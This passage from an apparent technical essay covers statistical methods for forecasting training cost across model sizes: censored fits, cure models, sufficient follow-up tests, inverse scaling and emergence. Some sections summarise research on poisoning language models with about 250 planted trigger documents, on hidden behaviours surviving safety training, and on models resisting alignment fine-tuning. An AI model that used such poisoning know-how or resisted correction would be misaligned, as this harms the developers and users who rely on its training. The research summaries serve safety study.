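| Straight line, three largest sizes only | −1.09 | 26 |
| Threshold model | −1.00 | 32 |

In the threshold model, the slope is the coefficient of log(N − N0). Ignoring a real threshold makes the straight line too steep, because models just above the threshold are unusually slow, and so makes the forecast for the large model too low. Dropping slow runs in the original sweep had the opposite effect, making the line too flat and the forecast too high. Treating the failures as slow runs was correct there, but here it gives the worst forecast in the table, because the line becomes even steeper to fit runs that don't follow it.

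A cure model doesn't solve the problem, because it can assign the four failures to the never-learner fraction but still fits a straight line through the successes, so its forecast is 15 steps. Leaving out the two smallest sizes helps more, but it means extrapolating further from fewer runs. If leaving out the smallest successful size noticeably raises the forecast, that is a sign of a threshold or some other bend in the trend.

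Underestimating how much training a model needs to acquire a dangerous behaviour errs on the side of caution. For a behaviour the developer wants, such as reliably refusing harmful requests, the same error leads the developer to budget too little training.

Adding a threshold as a precaution also has a drawback. The original invented sweep has no threshold, but a researcher could try thresholds of various sizes, refit the other parameters for each and compare the resulting likelihoods. This comparison is called a profile likelihood, and *Bayesian inference and model comparison for metallic fatigue data* (2015) uses it to assess fatigue limits.

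| Assumed threshold (billions of parameters) | Likelihood relative to no threshold | Forecast at 100 billion (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 42 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 59 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | about 140 |

Only the last threshold fits badly. The other two are almost as plausible as no threshold, and they multiply the forecast by up to 1.9. The forecast of 32 and its statistical interval assume a straight line, so a researcher who cannot rule out these two thresholds should report the range of forecasts they give as well as the interval.

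### Running the failures for longer

Under the fitted line, the four failures at 0.1 billion parameters have a joint probability of 0.95. If no run of that size can ever learn, the probability is 1, so the failures favour "never" over "not yet" by a likelihood ratio of only 1.05 to 1.

Training the same four runs for longer makes it much easier to tell whether the models need more time or would never learn. The table gives the ratio at larger training budgets if all four still fail, using the scatter of 0.22 from the censored fit.

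| Steps without success | Chance that one run fails, under the line | "Never" against "not yet" |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 1.05 to 1 |
| 20,000 | 0.82 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 31,600 | 0.50 | 16 to 1 |
| 50,000 | 0.18 | about 900 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.012 | about 57 million to 1 |

These ratios multiply the researcher's prior odds. Someone who initially put the probability that models of this size can never learn at 20 per cent would raise it to 80 per cent after 31,600 steps without learning. Small models use little computation per step, so rerunning all four from scratch for 31,600 steps takes only about a quarter more computation than one full-budget run at 1 billion parameters.

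In the invented sweep, two of the four runs would succeed during this extension, at about 15,800 and 25,100 steps. A single success shows that the model size is above the threshold for at least some seeds, but no number of failures can prove that it is below the threshold for every seed.

The ratio of 57 million to 1 is too uncertain to take literally. It depends on the far tail of the log-normal distribution, where the sweep has no data, and the Weibull fit to the same runs gives over a trillion to 1. The calculation also assumes that the four runs are independent. If a shared cause makes all four slow, they count as a single run and the ratio falls to 87 to 1.

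More importantly, the test compares "never" with only one version of "not yet", in which the number of steps needed to learn the behaviour follows a straight line down to the smallest size. If the line bends upwards and a model with 0.1 billion parameters typically needs 100,000 steps, four failures at 100,000 steps favour "never" by 16 to 1. If it typically needs 316,000 steps, the ratio is back to 1.05. A very long series of failures rules out the straight line, but a steeper curve with no threshold can always explain them.

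The fraction of runs that never learn would still be very uncertain after 100,000 steps without a success, because there are only four seeds. Longer training helps distinguish slow runs from stuck ones, but estimating how many runs get stuck requires more seeds.

Song and Ye sensibly give runs that remain in doubt a separate label. When they extended their grokking sweep to a new prime, they ran ten seeds at each of 19 network widths and recorded whether generalisation came later than memorisation. They found a delay in 30 runs and no delay in 157, and labelled the other three "unresolved".

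### Whether the budget was long enough

Cure models require training to continue until nearly every run that can learn the behaviour has learned it. Medical statisticians call this sufficient follow-up. Strictly, the longest observation time must be at least as long as the longest possible waiting time among the uncured. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain that if this condition fails, the data look the same whether a late censored case is a cured patient or an uncured one whose event would come later.

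A cure model can still produce an estimate in that situation. If the analyst assumes a log-normal or Weibull distribution for the uncured, the formula in principle has a unique solution for p, but that solution comes from the assumed shape of the tail. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite an analysis that applied cure models to six cancer trials at an earlier and a later date. The models gave meaningfully different estimates of average survival, with errors in no predictable direction.

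Maller and Zhou proposed the first test for sufficient follow-up in 1992. It compares the flat stretch at the end of the Kaplan–Meier curve with an equally long stretch just before the last event. If many events happened in that earlier stretch and none in the later one, the events have probably run out. If N is the number of events in the earlier stretch and n the number of cases, the test statistic is

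α = (1 − N/n)^n

and a value below 0.05 counts as evidence that follow-up was sufficient.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues apply a later version of the test to 261 leukaemia patients. The last relapse, death or treatment failure came at 1,679 days and the longest follow-up was 2,659 days, a gap of 980 days without an event. There were 19 events in the 980 days before the last event. This version of the test requires more than 9.41, so the follow-up was long enough by this test. The fitted cure fraction is 32 per cent.

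The invented sweep cannot pass this test, which needs at least ten successes in the earlier stretch. At 0.32 billion parameters, the last success is at 7,940 steps and the budget ends at 10,000, so the earlier stretch begins at 5,880 and contains one success. At 0.1 billion, there are no successes, so the test cannot be computed. No model size with fewer than ten successes can pass, which excludes most published sweeps.

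Mudunkotuwa and colleagues also describe a method called RECeUS that addresses both questions. The analyst fits models with and without a cure fraction and keeps the better one, allowing for how many parameters each has. If that is a cure model, its estimated cure fraction should be above 2.5 per cent, and the ratio of the uncured group's survivor function to the whole population's at the end of follow-up should be below 0.05. This ratio is 0.006 for the leukaemia patients. It is about 0.93 for the cure fit at 0.32 billion parameters in the invented sweep, so nearly all the apparent survival there could come from runs that are merely slow.

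The older tests have well-known faults. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, report that Maller and Zhou's original test declares follow-up sufficient too often when it isn't, and that its result can get worse as follow-up gets longer. *Exact and Asymptotic Tests for Sufficient Followup in Censored Survival Data* (2021) derives the distribution of the later version's statistic. But in simulations in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023), this version's error rate was also well above its nominal level, especially with long follow-up.

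The strict condition is also unrealistic, because a log-normal distribution has no longest possible waiting time and so no budget is ever sufficient. Yuen and Musta propose a practical version, in which follow-up is sufficient if fewer than, say, 1 per cent of the uncured would have their event after the study ends. Under the fitted line for the invented sweep, meeting this condition takes about 103,000 steps at 0.1 billion parameters, 32,500 at 0.32 billion and 10,300 at 1 billion. The budget of 10,000 steps is far too short at the two smallest sizes and slightly too short at the third.

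Yuen and Musta recommend assuming that follow-up was too short unless the data show otherwise or there is good reason to think it was long enough. This assumption suits scaling sweeps, because wrongly classifying small models as never learning removes the runs that constrain the fit at small sizes.

Each model size needs a separate check, because pooling the sizes can hide small models that haven't yet learned among large ones that learned early. Suppose that 4 per cent of the runs that can learn have not yet done so at the smallest of five sizes, and that all of them have at the other four. If each size has the same number of such runs, the pooled figure is 0.8 per cent, which passes the 1 per cent rule although the smallest size fails it. Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates*, make the same point about groups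 of patients. Their numerical example gives the pooled 99 per cent point as 2.77 when it is about 3.9, but this error doesn't affect their argument.

Requiring every group to pass its own test is safe but makes it very hard to declare follow-up sufficient. Yuen and colleagues therefore suggest testing only the group where follow-up is least likely to be sufficient. In a sweep where larger models need less training to acquire the behaviour, that group is the smallest size with at least one successful run, since a size without successes has no events to test.

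Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend first asking whether a cure is medically plausible, then looking for a long plateau in the survival curve, and only then running statistical tests. For a training sweep, the first step means asking why small models might never learn. Permanent failure is plausible if the behaviour competes with the rest of the training data, as in the OLMo runs with rare tasks, but slow learning is the more natural explanation if the training data consist almost entirely of examples of the behaviour.

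### Seeds that differ in hidden ways

Even a clear plateau can be misleading if some seeds are much slower than others. Suppose that at one model size, every run has a constant chance of acquiring the behaviour at each step. Half the seeds need 2,000 steps on average and the other half 50,000. After 10,000 steps almost all the fast seeds have succeeded, while most of the slow ones have not:

| Steps | Share of runs still without the behaviour |
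|---|---|
| 5,000 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 41% |
| 15,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 7% |
| 200,000 | 1% |

By 10,000 steps, the average hazard of the remaining runs has fallen to about a tenth of its starting value, although no single run's hazard has changed. The average fell because the fast seeds learned the behaviour and left the group. A researcher who stopped there would see the share of seeds that haven't learned level off at around 40 per cent, and could easily conclude that those seeds never will.

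The same thing happens in fatigue tests. At one strain level in Meeker and colleagues' data on nitinol, a nickel–titanium alloy, five wires broke early and the other five broke after a gap. If the test had ended during the gap, half the wires would have been runouts, and a cure model could have classified them as unbreakable.

This confusion has recently come up in a debate about AI agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, plots an agent's chance of completing a task against the time a human needs for it. Several analysts fitted survival curves to these plots and concluded that an agent's hazard of failure declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion does not follow from the plots. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, a mixture of constant hazards or a mixture of rising hazards can produce exactly the same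 curve.

Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once. Suppose that hidden difficulty multiplies a task's hazard throughout, and that repeated runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. Write S(t) for the chance that one run survives to time t, and k for the shape of the hazard within a task, where k = 1 means constant and k above 1 means rising. Then

chance that two runs of the same task both survive to t = S(2^(1/k) × t)

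With a constant hazard, two runs both survive to t exactly as often as one run survives to 2t, because two runs of the same task have twice the total hazard of one. A single curve gives S but not k, which comes from the second curve.

In a training sweep, a run "survives" until it acquires the behaviour, and the researcher needs more than one run with whatever makes a seed fast or slow. Rerunning the same seed exactly would reproduce the same result, but the researcher can keep the starting parameters and change the data order, or the reverse. If the starting parameters are responsible, as they were for the lucky neurons in the sparse-parity networks, two runs that share them should tend to succeed or fail together.

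In the example above, 49 per cent of runs fail to learn within 5,000 steps. Two runs can be trained from the same starting parameters. If those parameters alone decide whether a run learns quickly or slowly, both runs fail 41 per cent of the time, which is also the chance that one run fails for 10,000 steps. If there are no hidden differences between runs and each run's hazard falls over time, both fail only 24 per cent of the time. With enough pairs, we could tell these cases apart without training any run beyond the original budget.

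Strong agreement within pairs would not by itself distinguish slow seeds from permanently stuck ones, because it would occur in both cases. If the fast half were unchanged and the slow half could never learn, 54 per cent of single runs and 50 per cent of pairs would fail to learn within 5,000 steps. The difference between the two cases is small enough that measuring it reliably would take hundreds of pairs. Running the failed seeds for longer is a better way to tell them apart.

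Zhao applied the method to METR's published runs, and none of the main estimates showed a declining hazard. For the five most capable models in an older release of the data, runs from different batches suggested a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These findings rest on assumptions that Zhao says cannot be verified from the data, above all that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed.

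That assumption can also fail in training. Two runs launched together may share a faulty machine or a badly shuffled data file, which would make their results agree for reasons unrelated to their starting parameters. Zhao deals with the equivalent problem by comparing runs from different batches. A researcher pairing training runs can do the same by launching the two runs in each pair at different times and on different machines.

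## When larger models need more training, not less

All the fits so far assume that larger models acquire the behaviour sooner. That is a reasonable default, because larger models generally learn from fewer examples. But as models grow, the training needed can also stay the same, increase, or fall and then rise.

The table shows each pattern applied to the invented sweep, with the same scatter, seeds and budget as before. The middle columns show how many runs failed at each model size (in billions of parameters).

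| Rule for log10 cost | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | Typical cost at 100 billion (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls: 3.5 − x | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Flat: 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10,000 |
| Rises: 3.5 + x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 316,000 |
| Falls, then rises: 3 − x up to 1 billion, 3 + x above | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 100,000 |

Dropping the failures does the least harm when the training needed doesn't change with model size. The slope stays at zero, although the estimate falls from 10,000 steps to 6,300 at every size.

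When the cost rises, the failures are among the large models, closest to the size that the forecast is for:

| Fit to the rising sweep | Slope | Forecast at 100 billion (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the failures | +0.91 | 179,000 |
| Enter the budget, 10,000 steps | +0.78 | 87,000 |
| Censored fit, positive slopes ruled out | 0 | 3,400 |
| Censored fit, slope free | +1.00 | about 315,000 |

The worst forecast comes from a censored fit that treats the failures correctly but allows only flat or falling lines. The result is a flat line, with the scatter raised from 0.22 to 0.79 to account for the failures at 10 billion parameters as bad luck. Under this fit, every run has a 28 per cent chance of failing, whatever its size, and all four runs at 10 billion would fail in only about one sweep in 170. The forecast alone doesn't show how unlikely the fit makes those four failures.

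Even the correct fit is less certain than it was in the original sweep. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 110,000 to 890,000 steps, a factor of eight, up from five.

If the number of training steps needed falls and then rises as models get larger, the two trends can cancel in a straight-line fit. A straight line through the last sweep in the first table is flat and gives a forecast of 4,100 steps, when the true figure is 100,000.

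### Inverse scaling in performance

Researchers mostly use "inverse scaling" for something else, a task on which larger models perform worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks. The contest drew 99 submissions, and 11 won third prizes. The organisers gave no first or second prizes because no task met the criteria for them. They tested the submissions on models from several companies, covering five orders of magnitude in training compute.

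In one winning task, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually copy the mistake, while larger ones correct it more often. McKenzie and colleagues think that larger models rely more on what they memorised in training and less on the prompt. They propose three causes for the remaining tasks: models imitate bad patterns in their training data, do an easier task than the one in the prompt, or follow examples that are correct but misleading.

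Some of these trends reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest has 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one.

Wei and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that medium-sized models are good enough to do the easier distracting task, while the largest can ignore it and do the real one. They also point out that on many of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest model was at best slightly better than the smallest. On one prize task, the trend reversed in the other direction, with performance improving with size at first and then getting worse. McKenzie and colleagues warn that even the direction of a trend in small models may not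 hold in large ones.

Inverse scaling still occurs, although most tasks improve with model size, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models in four model families do worse. These problems make up 3.9 to 11.3 per cent of each benchmark. Some of the measured gap is probably due to chance, because the paper selected problems on which larger models scored lower. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) uses the term for tasks on which a model does worse when it reasons for longer, which has no direct bearing on model size.

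### Worse performance can go with cheaper learning

None of these studies measured how much training a model would need to do the task properly. A large model might score 40 per cent where a small one scores 60, yet need only a third as many training examples to reach 95 per cent. Performance would then show inverse scaling, even though the amount of training needed scaled in the ordinary way. The opposite combination is also possible, so evidence of inverse scaling in performance is not evidence of inverse scaling in the training needed, or vice versa.

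In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on chess games, web text and other data while withholding the training signal for one skill, such as getting out of check. They later restored the signal and measured how many tokens each model needed to reach a fixed level of skill, as a percentage of what a new model of the same size would need.

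As the chess models improved at the rest of the game, those without the signal fell further behind normal models at getting out of check. The gap in odds between them grew about fourfold over the range studied. But the withheld skill also took less training to learn. In one run of a 7-billion-parameter model that had missed the capitals of countries, learning them took 15, 11 and 1.8 per cent of the full amount at three successive checkpoints late in training.

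A model's current score was almost useless for predicting how much data it would need. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models from 207 runs that scored near the bottom. The score correctly predicted which model would need more data in 53 per cent of pairs, when guessing would give 50. The performance of a normal model of the same size at the same stage of training was a better predictor, correct for 85 per cent.

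The effect of size depended on what Marosi and Antal withheld. They measured the training needed to reach the required level as a percentage of what a new model of the same size needs. For single skills, with that predictor held equal, this percentage roughly halved for each tenfold increase in size. When they removed whole subjects, such as astronomy or the Rust programming language, from models of 20 to 300 million parameters, the percentage showed no trend with size, though a flat percentage can still mean fewer tokens for larger models. Some runs never reached the required level, including those from three earlier checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter models, and Marosi and Antal plot these as lower bounds.

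They also describe a study by Rathi and Radford (2026), who filtered medical text out of the training data of models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering held larger models back more, but fine-tuning restored the lost ability with less than 0.2 per cent of the original training tokens, and this share fell as model size increased. The falling share doesn't by itself show that larger models need fewer tokens to recover the ability, because the share would also fall if they needed the same number but had trained on more text.

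### Counting samples across sizes

The clearest evidence that the number of examples needed to teach a behaviour can stay the same as models grow comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data to give it a hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with three seeds for each configuration. They tried to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and found that 250 planted documents were enough to do this at every size, but 100 were too few at any size.

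The number of documents needed is interval-censored between 100 and 250 at every model size. The largest model has about 22 times as many parameters as the smallest, so any power law with an exponent between about −0.3 and +0.3 fits these bounds. An exponent of −1, as in the original invented sweep, does not fit, because the largest model would then need about 22 times fewer documents than the smallest. But a forecast for a model 100 times larger than the biggest tested could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction.

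The trend also depends on the unit. Souly and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more ordinary text, and the behaviour appeared at about the same fraction of the way through training at each size. The same experiment therefore gives three different slopes:

| Unit of cost | Change from 600 million to 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Planted documents | Roughly constant |
| Planted share of all training text | Falls about 22-fold |
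| All tokens read before the behaviour appears | Rises about 22-fold |

In a sweep that gives every model the same token budget, the largest models could then fail to acquire the behaviour, even though they need no more examples of it than the small ones.

Model size and the amount of ordinary text increased together, so opposite effects may be cancelling out. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, while the extra text dilutes the planted documents. They cite Bowen and colleagues (2024), who found larger models more susceptible to poisoning. But dilution seems weak, since halving or doubling the text for the two smaller models made little difference, and neither did increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples in a separate fine-tuning experiment.

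These results cover only a few narrow behaviours, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex ones may need more data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a given percentage of corrupted text harms general language ability more in larger models. This result measures overall damage, so it doesn't show how many examples a particular behaviour needs.

### Removing a trait

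The event in a sweep can also be the loss of a behaviour, for example when further training makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. A failed run is then one in which the model still has the behaviour when the training budget runs out.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters to give safe or positive responses, then fine-tuned them in the opposite direction on 100 to 2,000 examples. The larger models lost the first behaviour faster at the start but more slowly later. The direction of the trend may therefore depend on how large a drop in the score counts as the event. Larger models need fewer examples to reach a small drop but may need more to reach a large one.

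A separate experiment by Ji and colleagues tested whether models resist fine-tuning. It compared how hard it was to move a model forward along its fine-tuning path with how hard it was to move it back. Moving forward was always harder, but the difference did not clearly grow with model size. It was smaller for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model than for the 7-billion one in five of the nine comparisons, and larger in the other four. Ji and colleagues leave quantifying the relationship with size to future work.

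Other evidence suggests that some traits are harder to remove from large models. Souly and colleagues cite a study by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which hidden behaviours were more likely to survive safety training in larger models. If that holds generally, a sweep that measures how much training it takes to remove a behaviour would have most of its failures among the larger models, and a fitted line forced to slope downward with model size would greatly underestimate the training needed.

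Many studies of persistence use a single model size, so they cannot show how persistence changes with size. For example, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used about 3,000 documents to make an 8-billion-parameter model more considerate of animals. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning disappeared after 5,000 unrelated training examples.

A model's training history can matter as much as its size. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, models that had never learned a skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had learned it and then lost it. A single scaling curve therefore doesn't describe a sweep in which the small models never had a behaviour and the large one had it removed.

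### When the chance of success falls

A trend can also reverse because fewer runs succeed, even while the successful ones keep improving. Zhao and colleagues found this in a counting task, where a model gets two numbers and must list every number from the first to the second. They trained models on short lists and tested them on lists of 60 numbers, with 250 seeds at each size and up to 10,000 steps per run.

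Widening a four-layer network first lowered mean accuracy and then raised it. But among runs with at least 50 per cent accuracy, the mean rose steadily with width. The overall mean dipped because the share of runs that reached 50 per cent fell before recovering. Adding layers instead produced no such dip, so the number of parameters alone does not determine the trend.

Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy at the end of training, so their results don't show whether the successful runs also learned sooner in wider networks. A split between successful and failed runs can also affect a fit of the training steps needed at each model size. Suppose that in the original invented sweep, two of the four runs at 10 billion parameters never learn, and the other two succeed after 250 and 400 steps. An ordinary censored fit has a slope of −0.77, a scatter of 0.58 and a forecast of about 160 steps at 100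 billion parameters. It also gives a run at 100 billion about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to learn within the budget, although half the runs at 10 billion failed.

It is better to model the probability that a run succeeds separately from the number of steps a successful run needs. If models with 10 billion parameters have their own failure probability, the forecast from the same sweep is that runs that learn will take about 32 steps, but that many may not learn. The mixture cure model already has these two parts, but here it has to let the fraction of runs that never learn rise with model size, or rise and then fall.

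The two parts can also be combined. Suppose a developer keeps starting new runs until one succeeds and stops each failure at the budget B. If q is the probability that a run succeeds and c is the average cost of a successful run, the expected total is

c + B(1 − q)/q

because there are (1 − q)/q failures on average before the first success. With a budget of 10,000 steps, a model with c = 400 and q = 0.9 needs about 1,500 steps in total. A larger model with c = 100 and q = 0.5 needs 10,100. Successful runs are four times cheaper in the larger model, but getting one costs almost seven times as much.

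With only four seeds, q is very uncertain. If two of the four runs succeed, the 95 per cent interval for q is about 7 to 93 per cent.

### Checking direction and shape

The simplest check is to count the failures at each size before fitting anything. In the rising sweep, all six failures are among the eight runs at the two largest sizes. If size made no difference, this would happen about once in 1,400 sweeps. The count shows that the behaviour gets harder to acquire as models grow, but it doesn't distinguish slow runs from stuck ones.

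The fit should allow the slope to be positive or negative, and the researcher should report an interval for the slope. If models of every size typically needed 3,160 training steps to acquire the behaviour, and all twenty runs succeeded, the estimated slope would still be uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction. A small negative estimate is therefore weak evidence that larger models need fewer steps.

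Finally, the researcher should compare the straight line with one that can bend. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a general formula for scaling curves with several bends and test it on data held out from the fit. They find that where a trend reverses, the sum of two power laws describes it best. Applied to cost, with one term falling and the other rising, this gives

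cost = b × N^(−c) + g × N^h

where b, c, g and h are positive constants, and c here is an exponent. The cost is lowest at N = (bc/(gh))^(1/(c + h)). Caballero and colleagues developed their formula for performance, so applying it to training cost is an assumption.

In the invented sweep where cost falls and then rises, any reasonable bend fits far better than a straight line. But a bend that fits well can still give a bad forecast:

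| Shape | Likelihood relative to a straight line | Forecast at 100 billion (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 4,100 |
| Quadratic curve | about 50,000 | over 4 million |
| Two lines that meet at 1 billion | about 400,000 | about 95,000 |

The behaviour actually takes 100,000 steps to acquire. The likelihoods of the two bent shapes differ by a factor of only about eight, but their forecasts differ by a factor of more than forty. The comparison is good evidence against the straight line, but with five model sizes it is a poor way to choose a replacement.

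These checks can detect a reversal only within the range of sizes tested. If the number of steps needed fell with model size up to 10 billion parameters and then rose at the same rate, a 100-billion-parameter model would need about 3,160 steps instead of 32, and all twenty runs in the original sweep would look the same.

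## When sudden emergence makes small models a poor guide

Emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability above some size, can leave a sweep with no successes at all. Suppose that the cost of a behaviour follows the threshold rule with N0 at 20 billion parameters, so that

log10 cost = 3.5 − log10(N − 20)

All twenty runs in the invented sweep then fail, whatever their budget, yet a model with 100 billion parameters needs only about 40 steps.

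### A sweep with only failures

Failures alone are just as uninformative when there is no threshold. If we cut the budget to 5,000 steps for the two smallest sizes in the original invented sweep, all eight runs fail, because the fastest needs 5,010 steps. The table shows five lines a researcher might consider, with the scatter fixed at 0.22 because failures alone cannot determine it.

| Typical cost at 0.1 billion (steps) | Typical cost at 0.32 billion (steps) | Slope | Chance that all eight fail | Forecast at 100 billion (steps) |
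|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31,600 | 10,000 | −1 (true rule) | 0.70 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 31,600 | −1 | over 0.99 | 100 |
| 316,000 | 31,600 | −2 | over 0.99 | less than 1 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | over 0.99 | 100,000 |
| 31,600 | 100,000 | +1 | over 0.99 | 32 million |

Any line far enough above the budget at both sizes fits almost perfectly, so a forecast of less than one step fits the data about as well as a forecast of 32 million. The true rule has the lowest likelihood of the five because eight failures would be slightly unlucky under it. The likelihood keeps rising as the line moves up and never reaches a maximum, so fitting software will either fail to converge or return an enormous number of steps that depends on where its search stopped.

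Successes at even one other size would help. If the researcher knew that models with 1 billion parameters typically needed 3,160 steps to acquire the behaviour, the eight failures would rule out slopes flatter than about −0.45 at the 5 per cent level. If the line stays straight, the forecast at 100 billion would then be at most about 400 steps. It would still have no lower limit, because the failed runs don't limit how steep the slope could be, even when a censored likelihood uses all the information in them.

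The same thing happens with real models when researchers fit accuracy instead of cost. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Both scores were near zero, which left the curve almost unconstrained. It predicted close to 100 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12 per cent.

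### The dispute over emergence

Researchers disagree about whether small models make no progress before an ability appears or make progress that the usual tests miss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which models scored at chance up to some scale and well above chance at larger scales. They define an ability as emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from small models, a definition that *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) quotes.

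Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. When models add two four-digit numbers, for example, the share of exactly correct answers jumps as models grow, but the average distance from the correct answer shrinks gradually. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability 0.5, the whole answer is right 0.1 per cent of the time. At 0.8 this rises to 11 per cent, and at 0.95 to 60 per cent.

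The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) that both sides are partly right. Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump gets higher smoothly with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak does not conclude that emergence is an illusion, because many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require many steps to all be right. Until someone has solved such a task, we may not know how to divide it into parts that improve predictably, so even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might not tell us which new tasks it will solve.

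A smooth measure can also mislead. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, give the example of 10 + 11. Compared digit by digit, the answers 22 and 11 are equally far from 21, although 22 is wrong by 1 and 11 is wrong by 10. Some jumps also remain under a smooth measure. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still found emergence on two standard benchmarks when they scored models by the probability of the correct answer.

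The dispute was still open in 2026. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* describes recent work as attributing sudden jumps largely to the choice of metric, whereas the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* calls emergence one of the most interesting phenomena in scaling and notes that its suddenness is contested. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) take a middle position. They cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably, and they think well-chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity but not remove it. Schaeffer's *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) also addresses what remains unexplained.

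Models below the threshold may make hidden progress towards some behaviours and none towards others. Where there is hidden progress, a better measurement can recover it from failed runs for use in a scaling fit. Otherwise, a failed run gives only a lower bound.

### Predicting a transition from the data

A researcher with a good enough theory could predict where an ability will appear without seeing any model acquire it. Lubana and colleagues attempt this for an artificial language. They call an ability emergent only if performance on several tasks rises sharply at the same time, just as the model learns some structure in the data that those tasks depend on.

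The language used by Lubana and colleagues has a grammar and rules about which properties go with which things. A man can be tall and can walk, for example, but a telephone can't walk. These rules form a graph, with things on one side, properties on the other, and a link for each permitted pair. They compare learning to percolation on this graph, a process in which links appear at random. The first links create only small clusters, but past a critical number of links, many clusters join into one.

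In the standard theory of random graphs, E things and K properties form a large cluster once there are about √(E × K) links. With 1,000 of each, this takes about 1,000 links out of a million possible. With 1,000 things and 4,000 properties, it takes about 2,000 links. Such a theory therefore predicts how far the transition moves when the data change.

Lubana and colleagues report that their percolation model predicts the shifts they observed when they changed the language's structure. But they varied the amount of training data rather than model size. They also knew the graph describing that structure because they had written the language, and nobody has a comparable graph for dangerous chemistry.

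### Counting very rare successes

Without such a theory, a researcher needs to measure something in the failed runs that changes before the behaviour appears. One candidate is the success rate, measured finely enough to tell one success in 10,000 attempts from none.

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) use a method called PassUntil. For each question, they sample answers until one or two pass, then divide the number of passes by the number of samples to estimate the success rate. They stop at a large cap, such as 100,000 samples, so a question with no passes is itself censored. If all 100,000 samples fail, the success rate is below about 3 in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

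To extrapolate, they assume that the model's loss on each token of a correct answer falls as a power of model size. Multiplying the token probabilities gives

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α are constants. Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

log(−log success rate) = log c − α log N

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different mixtures of code and text. They fitted the results of models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used the fits to predict the results of one with 2.4 billion. The table compares a single fit to the average success rate with separate fits for each question.

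| Task | Actual success rate | Single fit | Separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date questions | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Guessing films from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

These forecasts are good, but the success rates they predict are very low. Hu and colleagues emphasise the first result, where the forecast is off by only 0.05 per cent, while the separate fits overestimate the emoji result by 19 per cent. The extrapolation is also short, since the target model is 1.6 times the size of the largest model in the fit and used about 2.6 times the compute. No task had a success rate above 6 per cent, so the test doesn't show whether the method can predict a jump to reliable performance.

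Hu and colleagues then tried eight tasks in which models must pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five, success grew faster than the formula allows, which they call accelerated emergence, so a straight line fitted to the small models' results would underestimate the large models. On the other three, one or both of the two smallest models had no passes in 100,000 samples. They fitted curves to the accelerating tasks after the fact and acknowledge that they are still far from predicting this acceleration.

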